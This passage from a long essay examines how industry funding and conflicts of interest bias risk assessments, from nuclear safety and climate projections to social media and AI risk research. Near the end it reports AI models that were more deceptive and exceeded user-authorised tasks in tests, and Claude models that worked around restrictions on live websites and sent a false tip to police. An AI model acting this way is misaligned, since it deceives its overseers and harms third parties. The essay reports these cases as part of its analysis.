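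The committee thought a private company would naturally be reluctant to pay for measures it considered unnecessary, and concluded that regulators should not have left protection against severe accidents to voluntary programmes. It also noted that the government had an incentive not to tighten the rules, because officials had told courts for years that the existing ones made reactors safe enough, and stricter rules would have implied that the old ones were inadequate. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired a separate parliamentary inquiry, called the accident "profoundly man-made," according to International Business Times UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*.

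Even these inquiries did not give a full account of the 2008 decision. According to Okuyama, prosecutors learned the details in 2012 and 2013, but the public learned them only when engineers testified at a criminal trial several years later. An outside reviewer who read only TEPCO's official tsunami assessment would have seen the figure of about 6 metres, with no sign that the company's own specialists no longer believed it.

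### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon employed scientists who studied global warming from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the temperature projections that these scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which was close to the actual rate. Their projections were at least as good as those of academic and government researchers at the time.

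Exxon's leaders told the public something different. In 1999, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections were based on unproven models or sheer speculation. Exxon also publicly raised the possibility of a coming ice age, which its own scientists had correctly rejected. It questioned whether anyone could detect human influence on the climate, although its scientists had predicted fairly accurately when that would become possible.

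The company replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. Nobody in 1980 could be sure the projections would come true, and accuracy is easier to judge afterwards. Exxon's scientists also published some of the work in academic journals, so not all of it was secret. But none of this explains why executives described the science as much less certain than their own specialists did.

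The NRC's reactor summary understated the uncertainty in an unreliable calculation, which helped the case for building reactors. Exxon exaggerated the uncertainty in fairly reliable projections, which helped the case for delaying limits on fossil fuels. A reader who checks only whether a company admits uncertainty will catch the first kind of distortion but may be misled by the second.

### Natural gas and university research

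Fossil fuel companies also fund energy research at universities. In *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences in about 1,700 reports from 26 university centres. Centres with substantial fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres less dependent on this funding wrote more neutrally about gas and more favourably about solar and hydroelectric power.

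This resembles the split between industry-linked and independent reviews of passive smoking, but the evidence is weaker because a favourable tone is not in itself an error. Gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal when burned, and an honest author may think that an important advantage. As with the tobacco reviews, the companies may have funded people who already agreed with them. Either way, policymakers who rely mainly on the funded centres will get a more favourable account of gas than they would elsewhere.

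A University of Texas report shows how a study can have a conflict of interest even without industry funding. In February 2012, the university's Energy Institute published a review of hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release gas from rock. The institute announced that it had found no direct link between fracking itself and contaminated groundwater, and traced many reported problems to other causes, such as surface spills. The university had paid for the work and presented it as independent.

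That July, the Public Accountability Initiative, a watchdog group, revealed that the project's leader, Charles Groat, sat on the board of Plains Exploration & Production, a company that used fracking. The company had paid him more than $400,000 in 2011, over twice his university salary, and he held a large amount of its stock. The report had mentioned none of this. Groat replied that he had only coordinated the work and had not altered the conclusions of the scientists who wrote it.

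The university asked three outsiders to investigate, led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin. They criticised Groat for not disclosing his position and concluded that the study's design, review and release fell short of scientific standards. They also thought the institute had publicised the findings selectively, in a way that suggested public concern had no scientific basis. They did not find that anyone had deliberately falsified the science. Groat retired, and the institute's director stepped down.

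The headline finding, that fracturing deep rock does not itself cause water pollution, was also narrower than it sounded. Most residents near gas wells wanted to know whether any part of the operation would pollute their water, including spills, wastewater and leaking wells. The institute led with a narrower question, whose answer was more favorable to the industry.

### Estimate, presentation or suppression?

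In these cases, the main failure was in how people handled the estimates. WASH-1400 is a partial exception because it made a real technical mistake by understating its uncertainty, but the worst distortion came from its summary and press release. TEPCO's managers shelved an estimate that their engineers believed, and the company kept it from the regulator for years. Exxon's executives contradicted projections that their scientists had partly published. The Texas institute oversold a narrow finding and hid its leader's interest in it.

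These cases don't show that internal industry estimates are usually sound. They became famous because a good internal estimate later came to light and embarrassed somebody. If a company's analysts make biased assumptions from the start, a court or historian will find no better estimate in the files. The rat studies and exposure limits in the chemical industry suggest that this happens too.

The cases also differ in what outsiders needed to discover the problem. Lewis and colleagues could criticise the reactor study because the government had published the calculations behind its summary, however obscurely. Outsiders could not have learned of the 15.7-metre wave estimate from TEPCO's official design figures. Outside experts can check the reasoning in an AI developer's reassuring risk report, but they also need to know whether employees produced a more worrying estimate that the report leaves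 out.

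## How can funding bias a risk assessment without fraud?

A company can obtain a reassuring risk assessment even if nobody lies or fabricates data. Every assessment depends on choices that competent experts could make differently, and a funder can influence those choices, pick the experts who make them, or decide which results other people see. A small amount of influence can be enough, as a simple calculation shows.

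### Small changes in a risk calculation

Suppose that an AI developer wants to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon. Its analysts expect 0.2 serious attempts a year, or one every five years. They think that the model's help would add 0.01 to an attempt's chance of success. The model should refuse to give such help, but they put the chance that its safeguards fail at 0.05. The yearly chance that the model causes a catastrophe is then

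0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the risk is ten times too high. Suppose other analysts choose numbers lower by a factor of 2.2.

| Input | First analysts | Second analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | One every 5 years | One every 11 years |
| Added chance of success | 1% | 0.45% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 5% | 2.3% |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 106,000 |

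The model now passes. Nobody has good enough data to rule out one attempt every 11 years in favor of one every five, or to rule out the new values for the other two inputs. But the three changes multiply, so they cut the estimate more than tenfold. In a calculation that multiplies ten inputs, an analyst could get the same tenfold cut by lowering each by about a fifth.

Real models of AI risk have this shape. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the nonprofit SaferAI that multiplies how often a dangerous chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that follows. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the first of these into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Because data are scarce, the modellers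 ask experts to estimate many of the numbers.

Murray and colleagues ask for ranges as well as best guesses, which helps. If each input in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the risk could lie anywhere between 1 in 270,000 and 1 in 370, and nobody could honestly say that the model meets the limit. They also argue that numbers make it easier to find out where people disagree. But experts have to judge the width of a range too, and a range that is too narrow can hide how uncertain the estimate is.

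Multiplying the inputs is itself a choice, because it assumes they are independent. The attackers who get past the safeguards may also be the ones best able to use the model's help. If the model adds 0.05 to their chance of success instead of 0.01, the risk is five times as high.

Honest mistakes in a risk assessment's inputs would partly cancel out. If each of three inputs were independently as likely to be too high as too low, all three would be too low only one time in eight. A funder's influence is more worrying because it can push every input the same way.

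### Shaping the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can push research in their favour without breaking any rules of science. The essay relies on examples, mostly about social media, so it is stronger evidence that these methods exist than of how common they are.

The simplest method is to withhold internal findings, as TEPCO did with its tsunami estimate. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on dangers to children who use its virtual reality products. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, which would leave the company with no findings to withhold. Meta replied that it would have deleted data only to protect children's privacy. In the example of the biological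 weapon, a developer might find in a private trial that its model adds 0.03 to an attacker's chance of success, but keep citing an older, published trial in which the increase was 0.01.

Selective publication, as with the antidepressant trials, is a milder form of bias. Suppose a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, and a small trial has a 60% chance of detecting this. A developer that runs ten such trials can expect four to find nothing. If it publishes only those four, a reader who thinks there were no others will calculate that all four would miss a real effect only 2.6% of the time, and will reasonably conclude that the model is probably harmless, even though all four teams did honest work. Smaller trials miss real effects more often, so they would give the developer more null results to publish.

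Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this "biased production" and distinguish it from "selective sharing," in which a company promotes independent studies that suit it. The tobacco industry did both. In the paper's computer model of scientists who share evidence, using both could in principle be very effective.

Outsiders rarely know whether a company is leaving its failures unpublished. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study in which a measure against hate speech failed. This doesn't prove that the company has unpublished failures, but it would be surprising if everything it tried had worked.

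Researchers can also design a study that is likely to produce a welcome answer. Twitter tested whether notes from users could slow the spread of misleading posts, and found that people engaged less with a post once it had a note. But most of the sharing happened before the note appeared, so notes reduced a post's total spread by much less. Standards of proof can vary in the same way. Meta's researchers accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual for a benefit to users' well-being, while studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election applied stricter tests. Each standard is defensible by itself. An AI developer could similarly give beginners one afternoon with its model instead of a month, and truthfully report that the model hardly helped them.

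Distraction, by contrast, can mislead even when the research is excellent. Coca-Cola has paid for many studies of how exercise affects weight. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) explains why even a perfectly rational reader might then worry less about sugary drinks. It uses the example of sneezing, which a cold or pollen can cause. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you have a cold and, separately, a 50% chance that the pollen count is high. You sneeze 80% of the time with either one alone, 90% with both, and 10% with neither. If you start sneezing, you should raise your estimate for the cold to 65%. If you then learn that the pollen count is high, you should lower it to 53%, because pollen already explains the sneezing.

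People know that obesity is common, so good evidence that inactivity causes it makes sugar seem less important. That inference is sound, but the company funding the research has chosen which cause people hear about. Several industries can do this at once, as when the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. An AI developer could pay for careful research on how much attackers learn from textbooks and search engines, and readers would then attribute less of the danger to its model.

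Finally, a company can keep outsiders from collecting evidence. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Even data that a company shares may be faulty. Meta gave academics a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users whose political leanings it had identified, and nobody noticed until several papers had come out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had done this on purpose, but the academics had no second source to check the data against. Outsiders could also see much more of what users did than of how the platforms worked, so they studied users, which made the platforms seem less responsible. An AI developer holds the records of how often customers try to misuse a model and how often they succeed. These are two of the three inputs in the example, and outsiders can hardly check them.

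### How honest scientists can produce a biased literature

A funder can also bias a whole field without affecting anyone's judgement. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can find scientists whose methods already favour its product and pay them to do more of the same work.

Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could endanger patients, and his colleagues judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and others measured how well the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded Morganroth's side, and when another early enthusiast found signs of deadly side effects, they cancelled his contracts. During the 1980s, counting irregular beats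 became the usual method, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his mind. Many industry-funded researchers also took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger.

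To show that the explanation does not depend on money unconsciously influencing these scientists, Holman and Bruner built a computer model that rules out such influence. Twenty simulated scientists compare the company's drug, which works 45% of the time, with a treatment that works 50% of the time. In each round, every scientist runs trials of whichever treatment seems better, then revises that belief based on their own and their colleagues' results. They do this using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

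The scientists use different methods, so they measure different success rates for the same drug. The model draws each scientist's rates at random from a bell curve centred on the true value. If the curve is wide, some scientists' methods will make the worse treatment look better, as counting irregular beats did.

The company funds every scientist whose methods overstate its drug's success by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money lets them run more trials but doesn't change their methods or reasoning. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field. Each scientist's chance of being copied is proportional to their share of all trials.

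Suppose that 20 scientists each run 75 trials a round and that five of them use methods the company likes. A newcomer has a 25% chance of copying one of those five. If the company pays for each of the five to run 100 extra trials, they will run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to about 44%. Newcomers who copy them also qualify for funding, so the company's preferred methods can keep spreading.

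In the simulations, the scientists became less likely to settle on the better treatment as their initial methods varied more and as the company spent more. When they all used the same methods, the company had nobody to select and its money made no difference. Public grants made the problem worse if they went to the most productive scientists. For example, a scientist who could run 60 trials alone and 80 with the company's help would pass a public funder's threshold of 75, and so receive a public grant as well. Public funding worked much better if the funder ignored the trials the company had paid for.

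Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no company could know in advance what each scientist's methods would find. Their version of the model has 100 scientists and a company that starts without this knowledge and learns from results whom to fund. The company could still stop the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and this was again easier when the scientists' methods varied more. A second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted much of the effect. Schöppl, in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, used a less simplified model of how scientists argue and still found industry influence to be a plausible threat.

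These simulations show that selection alone can bias a field, but they don't measure how much it has biased any real one, since the results depend on numbers that the modellers chose. AI risk research meets the main condition, because its methods vary widely. Murray and colleagues describe quantitative modelling of AI risk as "still in its infancy." A developer could fund the researchers whose methods tend to give a lower estimate of how much its model adds to an attacker's chance of success, such as 0.45% instead of 1%, without having to persuade anybody that the lower figure is right.

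### Experts who believe their own biased estimates

Working for one side can also change what an expert believes. This is hard to show from court cases, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, as tobacco companies may have done. Experimenters can rule out this kind of selection by assigning people to sides at random.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an investor had. Although no real business was at stake, auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

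In a second experiment, 56 volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate of its value and earned a bonus if they came close to a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They presumably believed these figures, since they were rewarded for accuracy and had nobody to please. They knew their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but they averaged $4.2 million below the professors.

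The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 1.8. If taking sides had the same effect on each of the three inputs in the biological weapon example, the final estimates would differ almost sixfold. Valuing a company is a different task from assessing AI risk. But the volunteers had worked for their clients only briefly, while an AI developer's staff may have worked there for years.

Advisers on a flat fee were also biased, and tying their pay to the client's success made no significant difference. Neither did getting to know the client personally, which a third experiment tested. The experiments used small groups and could have missed a moderate effect, but being on a side was enough to produce bias. If this holds for AI developers, taking away a safety researcher's shares would not remove the bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues,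 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware of it.

An experiment led by the psychologist Daniel Murrie comes closer to risk assessment. More than 100 forensic experts used standard instruments to score how dangerous the same four offenders were. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores, though not every expert was biased. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* adds that the scores often differed by more than the instruments' usual margin of error.

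The effect does not always appear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether a child's account of abuse was credible. Final ratings did not differ significantly between those working for the defence and those working with the prosecution, but the defence group put more weight on evidence against the child's account, by a margin that was only just significant. Having half of the participants compare the possible explanations in a structured table did not reduce this bias. All participants had also read a letter with their own side's arguments, which may have influenced them as much as loyalty did.

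Otzipka and Volbert note that the bias in Murrie's experiment was stronger on the less standardised of the two instruments. AI risk assessment may be especially vulnerable to such bias because analysts have no established instrument to constrain them.

### What a reader can detect

A careful reader of a finished paper can catch some of these problems, mainly the ones that leave a trace in its methods.

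| Route | What the paper may reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Burying internal findings | Usually nothing | Whether the company has less favourable results |
| Selective publication | At most, that all the company's published results are favourable | How many studies it ran |
| Design choices | Short trials, convenient measures or uneven standards of proof | Which designs the researchers tried first and dropped |
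| Selective funding | Who paid, if the authors disclose it | Whom the funder turned down |
| Distraction | Which causes the study examines | Which causes the funder chose not to study |
| Restricted data | Where the data came from and some of the gaps | Whether the missing data would change the answer |
| Self-serving judgement | The assumptions, if the authors state them | Whether the same experts would have chosen them for another client |

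Biased design choices are the easiest to catch, but only if the authors describe them fully. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call burying results perhaps the "least detectable" method. Selective funding is also hard to detect, because each paper may be sound and the bias appears only across the field.

The most useful check on a calculation like the one about biological weapons is to compare every input with other experts' estimates. One low input is weak evidence of bias, but finding all of them at the favourable end of the range is a reason for suspicion. This check depends on experts whom the industry did not select. If developers have funded most of the people who estimate such numbers, the whole range may be too low, and a biased estimate will look normal.

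## Is there evidence of the same bias in research on AI?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI risk estimates by who paid for them, so the evidence of funding bias is far weaker for AI than for drug trials. Researchers have counted how many authors have ties to technology companies and compared the topics that companies and universities study. They found that company ties are common and that company research covers some risks much better than others, but it is still unclear whether either has changed an estimate of risk.

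### Social media research

The closest field with good measurements is research on social media, where companies also control the data and sell the product under study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. A paper counted as tied to industry if at least one author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees in the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules. The researchers searched for these ties in a public database of scholarly work and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then confirmed every job and grant by hand from another source.

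By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie. But a reader checking each paper, including the authors' employers and the acknowledgements, would have found a tie in only 20% of the 295. In 227 papers, the authors declared no competing interests, yet 42% of those papers had a tie.

A small group of scientists held most of the ties to companies. 21% of authors had a tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Selective funding of the kind Holman and Bruner modeled would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if companies just prefer to work with famous scientists.

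Ties were also common among journal editors and reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified the academic editors of 167 papers. For 35% of these papers, the editor had a recent tie, and none of the papers disclosed it. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from this that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who were named.

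The study probably missed many ties. When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

The researchers also sorted the papers into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, often through experiments with false headlines, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern looks like the distraction that Coca-Cola's exercise research could cause, because it draws attention to users' choices and away from the product. But ties were about as common in mental health research as in the whole sample, even though evidence that social media harms teenagers could be very costly for Meta.

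The definition of a tie is broad. A Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about Facebook, and so does one earlier paper written with a Google employee. Such collaboration was the most common tie, and it may influence a scientist much less than a salary would. Two of the study's four authors disclose that Google or Meta once paid for their accommodation at conferences, and few readers would dismiss the study for that reason. More importantly, Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies. They also could not tell whether company money had changed what scientists studied or had gone to scientists who already studied those topics.

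### How common are company ties in AI research?

Whether AI research shows the same bias depends heavily on what one counts. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, using software to sort the authors' employers into companies and other institutions. About 28% of the papers had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third.

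*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) counted funding instead, using the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. It found that companies had funded 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. This method can identify a professor with a Google grant, whom a count of employers would miss, but it can miss Google's own staff, who need no grant. Neither method would find undisclosed ties like those found in social media research, so both figures probably understate how many papers have company ties.

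Most of these papers have little to do with acceptable risk. A Google author on a paper about machine translation, for example, is no cause for concern. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a more relevant example in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching rules. Five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added to the article later disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not identify those affiliations.

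Deciding how much evidence to demand before acting is the value judgement that Rudner described, and a high standard suits companies that new rules might restrict. But Casper and colleagues report no such ties for the other twelve authors, who made the same argument. The ties are therefore a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to reject it.

### What do companies choose to study?

Companies can also bias the evidence by studying some risks and neglecting others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave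 as intended) and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI and with problems that appear once people use it. They found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. But the gap is small, and it varies by topic. Dividing their counts by each group's total number of papers gives these shares:

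| Topic | Share of academic papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Factual and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation, but the share of their papers on errors was twice that of universities. Commercial interest could explain both, because customers complain when a chatbot invents facts, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never bought the product. But the numbers in the table are small, with only eight company papers on misinformation. Companies may also write less about medicine because they do not run hospitals.

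The study also left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, which contain much of their risk testing. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that emphasises unlikely catastrophes. Someone who sincerely holds that philosophy would study the same topics without being paid to, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

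*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, for evaluations of seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. In interviews, developers said such reporting was a low priority unless it helped people adopt the product or helped the company comply with rules.

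These interviews are some of the best evidence that commercial incentives affect what AI developers report, because the developers themselves gave that reason. But Reuel and colleagues excluded subjects such as biological weapons, which developers cover in most detail in their safety frameworks. A company that reports little about its electricity use may still test carefully whether its models could help someone make a pandemic virus.

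### Do estimates differ by funder?

To find out whether funding changes estimates of AI risk, researchers would need to compare how people with different funders estimate the same risk from the same model, as Oostrom did with pairs of antidepressants. No such study seems to exist. One obstacle is that few people outside the developers have enough data to make an independent estimate.

Surveys of researchers are a poor substitute for direct evidence of this bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their views varied widely, and most thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible. But they knew the results would be anonymous, so even a breakdown by employer would not show what a company's researchers would conclude in a report that their managers have to approve.

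The survey's authors also warn that such answers depend on how the question is asked. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. A funder that chose the wording could therefore change the results with little need to influence anyone's judgement.

A simple comparison by funder could also mislead because developers employ many safety specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Developers' staff could therefore give higher risk estimates than the average professor even if working for a developer had lowered their estimates.

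Medical software is one area of AI where researchers have compared results by funder. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software that detects broken bones in scans. In four industry-funded studies, the software found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in eleven studies without industry funding. But it also raised false alarms for 14% of patients without a fracture, compared with 10% in the other studies. The margins of error overlap, so both differences may be chance. Even if they are real, whether the industry-funded results are more favourable depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more fracture.

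Distrust of company research is much better documented than bias in its results. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics, several of whom questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research. A policy manager at a nonprofit complained that people trust AI companies because the companies supposedly have "the best scientists." Most interviewees worked at universities, which compete with companies for staff and influence. Opinions like these also cannot show whether a particular finding is wrong.

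### Disputes over in-house research

Several researchers have left AI companies after disputes about what they could publish. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics. In 2020 she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which warned about the energy that large language models use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google, which was developing such models, asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her.

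Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper too late for a proper internal review and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are normal criticisms for a reviewer, and some may have been fair. But an academic reviewer would have asked the authors to discuss the missing work, whereas Google could stop its employees from putting their names to the paper. The conference's own reviewers accepted it. Bosten and Kleinberg cite the dispute as an example of how commercial interests can cause critical research to be abandoned.

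OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, summarising a WIRED investigation, reported that the company had allegedly become more guarded about publishing unwelcome economic findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

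OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a message to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI should also build solutions to the problems it raises. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not also publish the findings.

The accusation is hard to assess because outsiders have not seen the unpublished work, which may have been weak. But Gizmodo reports that the chief economist who managed the research answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. Even if nobody forbids studies of job losses, an economist in that position has reason to expect that they will be less welcome than studies showing that AI saves workers time.

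Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, gave a less sinister explanation when he left in 2024. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its publications from so many angles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which worked on readiness for very advanced AI, and moving its staff to other teams. A company may hold back research out of general caution rather than to hide a danger, but the research is missing from the public record either way.

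### Findings that hurt the developer

Developers also publish findings that damage them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users authorised.

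This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce results the company does not want, and that its managers sometimes act on them. But customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that customers want but that endangers only other people. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

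In October 2026, Anthropic published an embarrassing report of its own, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

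Anthropic deserves credit for the report, which gave critics and regulators material to use against the company. But Anthropic chose when to publish and how to describe the harm, and the owners of the websites might have discovered some of the incidents anyway. As with the antidepressant trials, readers cannot tell from the published failures how many others remain private.

### Does the bias make AI look safer or more dangerous?

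Unlike a drug company, which has little to gain from exaggerating its own drug's side effects, an AI developer can benefit from making AI sound dangerous, because a system that could attack a country's computer networks must also be very capable. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the chief executives of both companies called in September for regulation and independent testing of their most powerful models. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

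Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thinks the warnings help large developers present themselves as the safest investment and keep smaller rivals out. "They're creating a wall or a moat," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

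The companies deny that their warnings are a sales tactic. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause delays a developer's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of real concern than a speech. People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, attributes calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex," but investors in technology may lose money if AI development slows.

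A developer could exaggerate one risk and understate another at the same time. It might gain by overstating what AI in general could do in five years, because such claims attract investors and support rules that only large companies can afford. It might also gain by understating the danger of a model it wants to release next month. Findings that a model is good at hacking can help or hurt its developer, because they advertise the model's skill to companies that want to defend their networks but can also trigger expensive safeguards.

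Bias in AI research is harder to correct for when readers don't know its direction. Suppose a developer estimates its model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 200,000, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. If readers knew that such estimates were usually three times too low, they could multiply by three, get about 1 in 67,000 and conclude that the model fails. If the estimate might just as easily be three times too high, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 600,000, and readers could not tell whether the model passes. When a model is ready to sell, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the developer loses revenue every month it waits.

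## What does disclosing conflicts of interest achieve?

Disclosure means publishing the ties that could influence a study. It is the easiest and most common response to a conflict of interest, but it does not remove the conflict. Its supporters hope that researchers will avoid ties they would have to admit, or that readers will allow for the bias. But readers of AI risk research can hardly correct for the bias, because they don't know how large it is or which way it runs.

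### What a full disclosure contains

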